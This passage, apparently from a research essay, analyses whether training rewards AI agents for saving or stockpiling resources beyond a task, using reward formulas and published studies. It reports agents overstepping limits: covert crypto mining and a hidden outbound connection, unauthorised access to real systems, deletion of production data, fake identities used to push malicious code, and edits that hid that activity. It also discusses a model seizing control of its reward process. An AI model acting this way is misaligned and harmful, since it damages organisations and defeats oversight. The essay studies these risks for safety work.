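The researchers largely removed the effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. Q-learning then never produced an agent that mostly cooperated. With population-based training, cooperation fell close to the level of the plain algorithm, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and replacement after every step. This didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender.

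Carlsmith notes that selection of this kind may exert much weaker pressure than gradient updates. Developers of language models also select among versions of a model, for example by keeping the one that scores best on a validation set. But if every task starts with a full budget, the units a model saved during training can't improve its validation score, so this selection doesn't reward saving them.

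### Training language models on linked tasks

Krueger and colleagues found accidental rewards for investing in the future. Later work with language models creates such rewards on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection that it can read during the next one. The return for an action in attempt $n$ is

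$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{k>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,k-n}\, g^{(k)},$$

where $g^{(k)}$ is the reward from attempt $k$, leaving out discounting within an attempt. With their default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6, a success on the second attempt adds 0.6 to the return for the first, and a success on the third adds 0.36. Training also scores the reflection by the reward on the next attempt. It is a stockpile in the purest form, since it can't improve the attempt that has just ended.

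The table gives success rates on two puzzle games and a simulated web shop, compared with the strongest method that trained on separate attempts.

| Task | Separate: first attempt | Separate: within three | Linked: first attempt | Linked: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

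On MineSweeper and Webshop, the model with linked training did worse on the first attempt but much better over three. If a success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, it scores about 0.60 on MineSweeper, against 0.54 for the comparison model. Under the linked return, later successes more than made up for the 7.9 points it lost on the first attempt, but separate scoring would not have credited the first attempt with those successes.

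Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to exploration. That fits the lack of a first-attempt loss on Sokoban, where the whole board is visible and there is less to find out. Another possible cause is that their model had a third as many first attempts to learn from. To equalise the amount of training data, they sampled 24 separate attempts per task for the rival method, but eight series of up to three attempts for their own.

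*MAGE* (2026), another method for training language agents across episodes, rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. With two episodes and no discounting within them, the return for the first is

$$r_1 + \gamma(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\gamma)\,r_1 + \gamma r_2.$$

A success in the first episode makes improvement in the second harder, so its net value is $1-\gamma$. At a $\gamma$ of 0.6, the agent would gain by trading a success now for an equally valuable one later. Under the formula Jiang and colleagues use, the agent would never gain from that trade.

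In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for investing in a later task only if it also completes the current one. The agent handles two similar tasks in a row in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, and can save the functions it writes for the first task. It earns an extra reward of 1 on the first task if it completes both tasks and uses one of those functions in the second. An agent that failed the first task because it focused on writing better functions would not get the bonus. Their agent completed all three tasks in 60.7% of AppWorld's scenarios, compared with 51.8% for ordinary GRPO, and generated less than half as many tokens. But Wang and colleagues had first trained it on examples from stronger models, so the improvement can't be due to the bonus alone.

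Linked training can also reward saving compute. Suppose the agent has 100 units for the easy task from the worked example, then another 100 for the hard one, and can carry leftovers forward. If success on the hard task adds 0.6 to the return for the easy one, the agent does best to save 22 units from the easy task. This lowers its chance of passing the easy task by 0.026 and raises its chance of passing the hard one by 0.073. If the hard task comes first, the agent should save nothing, because extra units would raise its chance of passing the easy one too little.

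### Several instances in one codebase

Suppose the two agents that share a codebase are instances of the same model, and each works on its own part. Leaving the 20 units for the second instance lowers the first's chance of passing by 0.04. If those units raise the second's chance from 0.60 to 0.70, the expected number of parts that pass rises by 0.06.

A shared reward for the whole project therefore favours the gift, while under separate scores the gift lowers the first instance's score by 0.04. Separate scores are useful to developers because, with ten instances, a shared score would depend mostly on what the other nine did. But they also penalise a model that helps its other instances because it cares about their success.

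The instances share the same parameters, so the second one's success also changes the model that gave it the extra compute. That update strengthens the actions the second instance took, such as the code it wrote with that compute, but not the first instance's decision to give. Training could still reinforce giving under separate scoring if the second instance helped the first in return before the first one finished, since the first instance's own score would then reflect the benefit.

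### Longer episodes and the last update

If the agent in the codebase receives a separate score each day, saving units on Monday for Tuesday lowers Monday's score and brings no reward. Lengthening the episode to a month, with one score for all the work, means the same saving can raise the agent's score.

Carlsmith points out that a model that wants only reward on a month-long episode would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward within the month. Building up money or access for such a plan could then earn reward, as harmless thrift can.

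Saving on the last day of the month still earns no reward. Developers could link one month to the next, but nothing that happens after the final update can affect training. To reward saving for use after that update, they would have to predict what the savings would do. Carlsmith thinks developers may need such predictions for goals a year away, because there isn't time to train on many year-long episodes. He expects these predictions to be noisier than real outcomes, and therefore worse at distinguishing the long-term goal that developers want from similar ones.

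In a series of three linked tasks, the best policy is to save on the first two when that helps and spend freely on the third. An agent can follow this policy only if it can tell which task is last. Suppose a leftover unit is worth 0.003 on each of the first two tasks and nothing on the third. An agent that can't tell the tasks apart learns from the average, 0.002, and may save on the last task as well, which is the same kind of mistake made by the agents that couldn't see the clock.

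Models can carry thrift into settings where it has no use. Yang and colleagues trained models to solve three maths problems in one response, with a shared token limit and no penalty for length. Tokens saved on one problem were available for the next. In a follow-up, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, give the value of extra reasoning on problem $i$ when $N$ problems share a limit:

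$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\Delta p_i - \sum_{k \in D} p_k\Big).$$

Here $\Delta p_i$ is the improvement on problem $i$, $D$ is the set of problems that the extra reasoning leaves no room to finish, and $p_k$ is the chance the model would otherwise have of solving problem $k$ in $D$. If more reasoning adds 0.10 to the chance of solving the first problem but leaves no room for another with a 0.60 chance, the score falls by 0.17. With only one problem, the model gains the full 0.10 because there are no other problems to leave unfinished.

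In the first study, the models still used fewer tokens than before this training when they had a single problem and up to 32,768 tokens to solve it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used 40–63% fewer, and one with 4 billion used 16–32% fewer. The larger model's accuracy rose on all five tests. The smaller model's accuracy rose on three, but fell from 91.4% to 87.6% on one and from 40.0% to 33.3% on another, a difference of two problems out of 30. So most of the reasoning they dropped was probably of little use. Where accuracy fell, the smaller model may have been giving up reward to save tokens it could no longer use.

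## Which resources could outlast the task?

The smaller model that Yang and colleagues trained kept saving tokens when it had no other problem to use them on. Whether leftover resources have any later use depends on what happens to them when the task ends. Developers usually train agents in sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments that they can restart at will. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the software behind an agent called ROME. The team can stop a sandbox and free the machines it runs on, or reset it to its default state, which removes any files the agent left behind. It can also save the sandbox's current state, with the agent's files, as an image from which later runs start.

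However, a reset affects only the sandbox. If the agent has opened an account on an outside website, the account stays open until somebody closes it. A resource that outlasts the task has carry-over value only if the policy also expects that it, or someone it cares about, will be able to use what remains.

### Compute

Unspent tokens don't normally carry over. A limit of 32,768 tokens applies to each response separately, so a short response doesn't raise the limit for the next one. Machine time can't be stored either. If nobody uses a processor between three and four o'clock, that hour of computing is lost. An agent that stops at 80 units therefore keeps nothing for itself, unless its developers let unused units carry forward.

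Leftover compute can be useful when agents share it. Suppose ten agents draw on one pool, each has 100 units for the easy task from the worked example, and any units one agent leaves are split equally among the other nine. An agent that stops at 80 lowers its own chance of passing by 0.022. The others get about two extra units each, which adds only 0.014 expected passes in total, because more compute barely helps on the easy task after 100 units. If the other nine have the hard task, the same 20 units add 0.073 expected passes. A policy that gave equal weight to all ten agents' passes would leave compute for agents with harder tasks and use its full share when the tasks were alike. If each agent is scored separately, the one that stops at 80 has a reward gap of 0.022 in both cases.

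Saving resources for other agents helps them only if they can use what is left. In training, each rollout generally has its own fixed token limit, so an agent that finishes early frees some machine time but doesn't give the others any more tokens. The main effect is that the developers' training run ends sooner.

To make compute last, an agent would have to turn it into something else, such as notes, stored results or money. Some agent software provides a place for notes, such as the to-do file that ROME can read and update across sessions. Writing detailed notes there for a later session would be stockpiling, because the agent could have used the same tokens to improve its score on the current task. Withholding compute looks more ordinary. The agent reasons briefly, runs fewer tests or submits early, which it might also do for other reasons.

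### Time

Time passes whether or not an agent works. A language model runs only when a program calls it, so it can't think during a minute left over at the end of a rollout. Finishing a five-minute task in four minutes is useful only if the agent can do something else with the fifth.

Suppose a new task arrives whenever the agent finishes one. If the agent passes 74% of tasks when it spends five minutes on each and 70% when it spends four, it passes about 8.9 tasks an hour at five minutes each and 10.5 at four. A deployed agent trying to pass as many tasks as possible would have a reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping a final check, even though it would lose an average of 0.04 reward per task. In training, the developers decide how many attempts to sample, so the policy doesn't get more tasks by hurrying.

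Carlsmith suggests that a model may measure time by counting the steps of a simulated environment, the tokens it has read and written, or the forward passes it can make, rather than in minutes. (A forward pass is one run of the network, which normally produces one token.) This "model time" can differ from calendar time because developers may pause and restart training or run a simulation at varying speeds, and a user may wait days before replying.

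Suppose an agent has learned to get results within 100 steps. In training, it starts a long computation at step 60 and the simulator skips ahead, so the result arrives at step 61. In deployment, the same computation takes a week. The agent may still count the result as one step away and work towards it, although a week is far longer than any episode it trained on. It would then be planning a week ahead without having learned to care about anything after its last step. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch between steps and calendar time favours beyond-episode goals, because an episode is a stretch of calendar time and a limit counted in steps need not keep a goal within it.

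As with leftover tokens, an agent that finishes in 80 of its 100 steps can't use the other 20 in its next task unless the developers allow it.

### Money

Unspent money lasts as long as the account that holds it, and in training that account is often part of a simulation. To produce training data, the ROME team built a simulated web shop with real product catalogues, where an agent could place orders. It also built simulated billing systems that stored their data in program variables. Resetting such a system returns every balance to its starting value, however much the agent left unspent.

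A deployed agent with access to a company's account may find that $20 it didn't spend is still there next week. But the money belongs to the company, which may give it to another project. To be sure of having it later, the agent would have to move it to an account it controls. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy, where they can set up businesses and exchange funds. Moving money into a wallet is stockpiling, and it's much easier to notice than leaving the money unspent.

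An agent could save money for later use by choosing the cheapest supplier or declining to pay for information. Suppose a $10 dataset would raise its chance of passing the current task from 0.70 to 0.74. The agent can't buy half the dataset, so it weighs giving up the full 0.04 gain against what the $10 would be worth to it later. On tasks that score the money left at the end, saving money can increase the reward instead.

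### Credentials

A credential, such as a password or an access token, usually keeps working however often an agent uses it, unless it comes with a quota or its owner withdraws it. To preserve it, the agent has to avoid actions that might lead someone to revoke it, not just use it less.

Suppose an agent could raise its chance of passing by 0.04 by sending requests faster than a website's rules allow, with a 10% risk that the site closes its account. Losing the account would lower the expected reward on the current task by 0.2, so the risk costs 0.02 and the shortcut is still worth 0.02 overall. A policy that cares only about reward takes it. A policy that also values later use of the account at 0.3 puts the cost of the risk at

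$$0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.05,$$

and declines. Its reward gap is 0.02. If the shortcut had added only 0.01 to the chance of passing, both policies would have declined it and neither would have lost anything. An agent can therefore be quite careful with its credentials before the care costs any reward, and users would probably welcome some of the care that does.

Stockpiling credentials uses up steps. If opening an extra account takes five of the agent's 100 units of compute, it lowers the chance of passing by 0.004 on the easy task and by 0.019 on the hard one. Unlike five leftover units, the account can be useful many times. If it is worth 0.001 on each of 20 later tasks, it is worth 0.02 in total, which is just enough to justify opening it even on the hard task. A policy that puts a small weight on later outcomes may therefore gain more from collecting access than from leaving compute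 unused.

Real credentials often remain useful after the work that required them, unlike credentials for a simulated service, which stop being useful when the simulation ends. NHI Mgmt Group, which collects cases of misused machine credentials, describes an AI coding agent at the company PocketOS that found a long-lived token in a file unrelated to its assignment. The token gave the agent administrative rights well beyond the test system it was working on. The agent immediately used this access, rather than keeping it for later, and deleted the company's production data and backups in about nine seconds.

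### Goodwill

An agent usually earns goodwill by doing its task well. If a human grades the work, pleasing the grader can raise the reward directly. Preserving goodwill reduces reward only when the score depends on doing something that another person will dislike, or when helping someone takes resources away from the task.

A good relationship with a negotiating partner is one such resource. Suppose a seller could reduce a price by up to $50, and the agent's reward is the fraction of that reduction it obtains. If the agent presses hard, it gets $40 off, for a reward of 0.8. If it settles for $30 to stay on good terms, its reward is 0.6. If the two must also agree on delivery dates later in the same episode, settling for $30 may earn more reward overall. Otherwise, the agent gives up 0.2 to preserve a relationship that doesn't count toward its reward.

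Unwelcome corrections work the same way. An agent reviewing a business plan might find ten serious flaws and mention only eight because the founder is already annoyed. If the reward is the fraction of flaws reported, the agent loses 0.2 in reward. For favours, the loss depends on what the agent gives away, such as the 20 units of compute in the shared codebase.

A person may remember good treatment for years, but the user in a training task is often another language model. The ROME team used language models to simulate users in some of its tool-use tasks. A simulated user's opinion of the agent ends with the rollout, unless the developers save the conversation and supply it again. In deployment, goodwill may attach to an account, a product name or the company behind it, so a different model may benefit from goodwill that this one earned. Asking for a favour can use up goodwill, but ordinary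 cooperation may increase it.

An agent that can easily replace its identity has little reason to hold back for the sake of its reputation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that agents in a cybersecurity test had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. One agent, powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5, created false identities and pressed a volunteer on a software project to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

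### When the policy is wrong about what lasts

A policy decides whether to save before it finds out what the reset will delete. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to a leftover unit surviving in a form that it can use, and let $v$ be what the unit would then be worth to it, measured in reward. The $m$ in the stopping rule is

$$m = qv.$$

Suppose $v$ is 0.005 and the policy is in a training sandbox that its developers will delete, along with any leftover units, whatever the policy believes. If it knows this, $m$ is zero and it has no reason to save. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it is in a real deployment where leftover units carry over, $m$ is 0.0015, so it saves on the easy task but not on the hard one. If it is certain that it is in such a deployment, $m$ is 0.005 and it saves on both.

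The policy's belief determines how much of its resources it uses on the task, so it loses the same amount of reward whether the belief is true or false. The truth of the belief affects only whether anyone benefits later. With these numbers, the policy starts to save on the easy task once $q$ exceeds about 15%, but on the hard task only above about 74%. A small doubt about whether it is in training can therefore make it save on easy tasks without changing its behaviour on hard ones.

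A model that has learned to save tokens on linked tasks may act as though unused tokens always carry over, without stating this belief or working out a probability. A model may also correctly recognise that it is in training but still be wrong about the budget, for example by assuming that its unused tokens go to other instances.

Models have made the opposite mistake, treating real systems as part of a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later counted four incidents. Each happened during an evaluation in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet.

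Forkast reported an incident in which the model recognised in its reasoning that an action was not okay, then convinced itself that its environment was simulated, partly because the calendar showed 2026. The date may have seemed implausible because the model had learned mostly from earlier text, though this is a guess. The software package it had published stayed online for about an hour. An agent that expected everything to vanish would have seen no reason to save resources, even though its actions had effects outside the sandbox.

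Forkast reported that an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that the systems were real, but in two of four runs concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. A model that reasoned this way could be right about the internet connection and still expect the whole setting to disappear after the task.

Overestimating $q$ and underestimating it affect reward differently. In an ordinary training sandbox, nothing carries over, so a policy that overestimates $q$ may save resources and lose reward, while a policy that expects everything to vanish is correct and spends its whole budget. If the second policy keeps that expectation in deployment, it may waste money or access that its user could have used again, but training scores don't include that loss.

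### Agents that took or kept more than the task needed

The most widely discussed report of diverted compute comes from the development of ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code.

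The researchers concluded that the agent had used their processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in one instance, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. They write that the agent wasn't instructed to do either and didn't need to for its tasks. They call the actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools.

If their account is right, the mining was unauthorised acquisition, and it turned compute, which can't be stored, into something that can. It is much less clear that the agent was saving for later. Their account includes no later use for any coins and no report that the mining lowered the agent's task scores. The loss they describe was to the developers, who had less compute for training. A score based only on the task would not reflect that loss, except through the steps the agent used for mining.

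The agent's motive is also disputed. The LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* claims that the agent sought money to help with its assigned task. Commenters objected that the researchers never say this. One also noticed that the paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, before the section on ROME's own training. The model responsible may therefore have been one of the stronger models that generated examples for ROME, although the researchers' references to reinforcement learning suggest otherwise.

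Another commenter quoted a follow-up attributed to Alibaba. It describes a model that was assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find. If that account is right, the mining was a strange way of doing the assigned job and doesn't show the agent acquiring resources for their own sake or saving them. The quoted passage doesn't explain the connection to the outside computer. Because the two accounts conflict, the case is weak evidence about what the agent wanted.

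The AISI test is a clearer example of resources passing from one run to another. AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) notes that later agents found and used these.

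The accounts lasted because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and the accounts were outside the sandbox. They did carry over, but the agents may have been pursuing only their current tasks. An agent that opens an account for its own task leaves it behind without any extra effort, and an offer to collaborate might bring help before its own run ends. The instructions for reuse fit stockpiling better, since they took effort to write and were useful mainly to others. But an agent might also have written them in the hope of finding a partner for its current challenge.

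OpenAI's agents also passed resources to one another before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scientific American reported that the agents exchanged credentials and other material over several weeks through an internal software system. When OpenAI revoked the credentials and deleted their message board, the agents built another and resumed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a model that used substantial compute and stolen credentials to pursue its assigned challenge.

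Some agents in the incident came closer to giving up reward for others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group. Many of the agents involved had tasks they couldn't complete as intended, so they may have had little reward to lose, and the information could have helped them too.

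In most of these cases, the assigned task is enough to explain why the agents sought more access. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found that across dozens of breaches, humans set the objective and agents improvised the means. Schneier read the instructions in the AISI test and concluded that the models had exploited loopholes rather than broken rules. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that he takes the incidents very seriously because agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes that looked useful. None of this behaviour requires a goal beyond the episode. An agent would show saving for later only if it left a useful resource unspent, or worked to build one up, while expecting no benefit on the current task.

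| Resource | Does use deplete it? | Does it survive a reset? | What would holding it back look like? | What would the task lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, and unused machine time is lost too | Not normally, though saved notes or results can | Brief reasoning, fewer tests, early submission | The extra chance of success from further work |
| Time | It passes whether or not the agent works | No | Finishing early, skipping a final check | Any improvement the remaining time would have allowed |
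| Money | Yes | A simulated balance doesn't; a real account does | Declining a useful purchase, moving funds elsewhere | Whatever the purchase would have added |
| Credentials | Rarely, unless they have a quota | Simulated ones don't; real ones last until they expire or someone revokes them | Avoiding actions that risk revocation, opening spare accounts | The gain from the risky action, or the steps spent on new accounts |
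| Goodwill | Sometimes; good work usually adds to it | A simulated user's doesn't; a real person's can | Softer bargaining, omitted corrections, favours | Often nothing; otherwise a worse deal, missed points or the resources given away |

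## How often do training tasks reward spending everything?

How much reward an agent loses by holding back resources or effort depends on how developers score the task. In some tasks, they reward success and set a budget larger than the agent needs. In others, the budget runs out before the agent has done all it could. Some scores keep rising with effort, some deduct for what the agent uses, and a few count what it has left at the end. The leading AI laboratories don't publish their full task mixes, so nobody outside them can say how often each rule applies in training. Public training recipes and benchmarks do show which rules exist and whether spending or saving earns more under each.

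### Rewards for the result alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses something close to a pure outcome reward. For maths, coding and logic problems, it adds a reward for a correct answer to an equally weighted reward for the required format. The total doesn't depend on length, so a policy has to use enough tokens to solve the problem, but using the rest of the budget doesn't increase its reward.

The model's average response nevertheless grew longer during training. More reasoning probably helped it solve problems, but the algorithm may also have favoured length. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that GRPO averages its correction over the tokens of each response. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the correction it would in one of 1,000, so long, rambling wrong answers can persist even though they earn no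 reward.

Whether a budget binds depends on its size as well as the task. *DeskCraft* (2026) tests agents on professional work in desktop software. The model Kimi K2.6 completed 17.0% of the tasks within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100. It completed another 13 tasks after step 100, and none after step 200. A cap of 25 steps would have cut off many attempts that were going to succeed, while a cap of 200 would have cut off none. (An agent that knew it had only 25 steps might have hurried, so these figures don't measure exactly what such a cap costs.)

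When a budget limits how well an agent can perform, the agent usually does best to use all of it. Token limits are an exception, because the answer has to fit inside them. *DAPO* notes that developers by default penalise a response that is cut off at the limit, even if its reasoning is sound. Suppose one model aims to use 90% of the limit, overruns on 2% of attempts and is right on 70% of the rest. Another aims to use 98%, overruns on 30% and is right on 72% of the rest. The first model succeeds on about 69% of attempts and the second on about 50%. The first earns more reward because its unused tokens make overruns less likely, even though it never uses them later. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this risk for a search agent by limiting only its searches, so the agent can still reason and answer after the last one.

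A limit can also apply to money. In an example training task from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model plans a trip. If it books a hotel costing 800 yuan or more for the second night, that day's lunch and dinner must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Meals costing 340 yuan pass this check just as meals costing 200 do, so the model gains nothing by saving more than the limit requires.

### Scores that keep rising with effort

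Some tasks have no point at which the agent is finished. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which an agent does AI research on a fixed budget and can check its balance at any time. The agent uses the budget to generate data and to train and evaluate candidate models. When the budget runs out, the agent can do nothing more that draws on it, and any training run in progress stops.

If the score is the quality of the best model the agent produces, leftover budget is a lost chance to produce a better one. The agent then scores highest by spending everything, provided it doesn't start a training run that it can't finish within the budget. The last part of the budget may add very little, though.

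Written answers can also improve after they are good enough to pass a simple check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes search tasks that a model grades with rubrics covering several aspects of quality. An agent might raise its score by checking another source or explaining a point more clearly, until it reaches the maximum.

### A length penalty, worked through

A cost penalty makes the agent give up some reward for what it uses. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adds a length term. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, its settings give

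$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le 16{,}384, \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480, \\[6pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

Correct answers of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens both earn $1 + 0 = 1$, so there is no reward for saving tokens below the threshold. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is 2,048 over the threshold, so it earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

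Above that length, the expected reward depends on both the penalty and the chance of success. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises the reward by 2. Going from 16,384 to 18,432 tokens lowers it by 0.5, so the extra reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. Few problems are likely to benefit that much from more reasoning so late.

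The researchers added their techniques one at a time, and the score on the maths competition AIME 2024 rose from 38 to 41 when they introduced this penalty. *VL Norm* (2025) found less benefit on a number puzzle with a smaller model, where the penalty produced the shortest responses of the methods compared, limiting exploration and performance. *ReSPO* (2026) uses a tighter version, in which the deduction starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 1 at the response limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the same penalty to agents with different budgets by setting the threshold at each task's budget.

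Other developers reward savings well below the limit. *HMPO* (2026) sets a budget of $b$ tokens and gives a correct answer of $n$ tokens the reward

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \cos\frac{\pi n}{2b} + \lambda\right)$$

if $n$ is below $b$, and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 4,000 and a $\lambda$ of 0.2, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 1, one of 3,000 earns about 0.58 and one of 4,000 earns nothing. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also describes a length reward that applies only to correct answers.

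This condition matters because a model can always save tokens by giving up. When Yang and colleagues tried an explicit length penalty, the model learned to write so little that its accuracy fell to zero. They think this happened because the penalty applied to every token, including those the model needs for correct reasoning. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) instead gives wrong answers more reward when they are longer, so a policy that quits early on hard problems gets less reward.

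Some developers set a target rather than a ceiling. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) tells the model how many tokens to think for and scores it by

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,|l_{\text{target}} - l_y|,$$

where $l_y$ is the length of its response and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and the target is 4,000, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens loses 0.1, exactly as one of 5,000 does. The model earns most by spending the stated amount, and a policy that saved tokens for its own reasons would lose reward even when its answers were right. *BudgetThinker* (2025) also penalises deviation in both directions, but makes overshooting considerably more expensive than undershooting.

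### When a saver scores as well as an efficient policy

Consider again the easy task on which the agent has 100 units of compute, and suppose its developers deduct $c = 0.0015$ for each unit it uses. The training score is

$$S(x) = R(x) - cx,$$

which is highest where $R'(x) = c$. This is the earlier stopping rule, with the developers' price $c$ in place of the value $m$ that the policy gives to a leftover unit. An agent that spends everything passes 98.2% of the time and scores 0.832 after the deduction. One that stops at 82 units passes 96.3% of the time and scores 0.839.

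A policy that ignores the penalty but values each leftover unit at 0.0015 for use after the episode also stops at 82 units and scores 0.839. Without the penalty, its saving lowered its reward by 0.019. With the penalty, it earns the highest possible score, and training favours it over an agent that spends everything. An efficient policy would produce the same rollouts with the same scores, so the update can't favour one over the other.

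The two values don't have to match exactly. A policy with an $m$ of 0.001 uses 92 units and scores 0.837, and one with an $m$ of 0.002 uses 75 units and scores 0.838. Both do better than spending everything. At an $m$ of 0.003, the policy uses 65 units and scores 0.828, which is slightly worse than that.

A policy might also give weight to both the deduction and later use, in which case it would add the two values and stop where the marginal return equals $c + m$. If both are 0.0015, it uses 65 units, which is too few for the best score, so training would tend to increase its spending. But training could do that by weakening the policy's response to the deduction, while leaving intact the weight it gives to later use.

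The pressure to save can be strong even when the bonus for saving is small. In its usual form, GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. Suppose a group has two answers, both correct, and a length bonus makes their rewards 1.00 for the shorter and 0.99 for the longer. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for one correct and one wrong answer. *DAPO* avoids this on problems the model always solves, because it discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

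Sun and colleagues deliberately put most of the pressure to save searches on easy questions. Their search agent earns a bonus for a correct answer that leaves searches unused. The bonus is the share of the search budget left, multiplied by a score that runs from 1 for the correct attempt with the fewest searches to 0 for the one with the most. If the budget is five searches and the correct attempts use between one and four, an attempt that uses one gets $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, and an attempt that uses four gets $0.2 \times 0 = 0$. The bonus is weighted more heavily when a larger share of attempts are correct. A policy with a low $m$ also does most of its saving on easy tasks, so it would save mainly where the bonus has the most weight.

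The bonus didn't make the agent less accurate. In one comparison, using Qwen3-4B on the question set 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy was 37.5% with the bonus and 34.8% without it. The agent also made fewer searches, about 1.1 per question instead of 1.5. Many of the searches it skipped were evidently of little use, which is why developers want such rewards.

Large developers also use such penalties. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Moonshot, includes a length penalty among its methods for getting shorter answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a "length constraint reward model" limited performance, which improved when the developers removed the restriction. A deployed model that stops before reaching its best answer may therefore be doing what earned reward in training.

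Changing the penalty for using compute can distinguish an efficient policy from one that saves for later. If the developers tell the agent that compute carries no penalty for one task, the efficient policy uses all 100 units, while the saving policy still stops at 82. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning. A policy with the same $m$ at every level would fit at most one of these penalties well. But the developers trained a separate specialist model for each level, so a specialist with a fixed $m$ could still fit the one penalty it was trained with.

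A length penalty that adjusts during training can accommodate a model that saves tokens. *LACONIC* (2026) varies the strength of its penalty to bring the average response below a set number of tokens and keep it near that number. If a model already writes less for reasons unrelated to the penalty, a weaker penalty is enough to reach the target.

Penalties on tokens or compute hide saving only when it reduces the measured usage. An agent that writes notes for a later copy of itself uses extra tokens, so the penalty reduces its reward further. A token penalty also doesn't reward leaving money in an account or keeping a supplier's goodwill.

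### Tasks that count what is left

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, and its main score is its final net worth, which includes the cash it holds, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. *AutoVend* (2026) applies a similar rule to a network of 20 machines over 180 days, and the agent starts with 40,000 in cash. Stock counts at cost unless it has expired, so buying it doesn't change the score at first. The agent gains by selling goods for more than they cost, and loses through rent, labour, fees, fines and waste.

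Suppose the agent buys 100 items for 1 each and sells 60 of them for 2 each. If the other 40 are still good on the last day, it has gained 60 before running costs. If they expire, it has gained only 20 and may owe a fine. Spending all its cash on stock would be a poor plan, but so would spending none, because it would have nothing to sell. The best plan is to buy what it expects to sell at a profit and keep the rest of its cash.

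An agent that wanted money for use after the run would behave much the same way, since it would also want the highest net worth on the last day. It would lose almost no reward by pursuing that later goal. The two aims would diverge if the later plan needed something the score leaves out, or if the agent moved money to an account the scorer doesn't count.

A benchmark can reward saving one resource and using all of another. *Vending-Bench* counts leftover money but doesn't deduct anything for the agent's effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth of the models tested, $2,217.93 over five runs, but its sales stopped after 102 days on average, 82.2% of the way through the run. It could have sold more by continuing to restock the machine.

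Saving a resource also earns more reward when the agent needs it later in the same episode. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied this with simulated vehicles and robots in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a car has to carry goods up a mountain and unload them at the top. Unloading uses up the goods, and the car can't get more during the episode, so the best plan is to unload nothing until it reaches the top.

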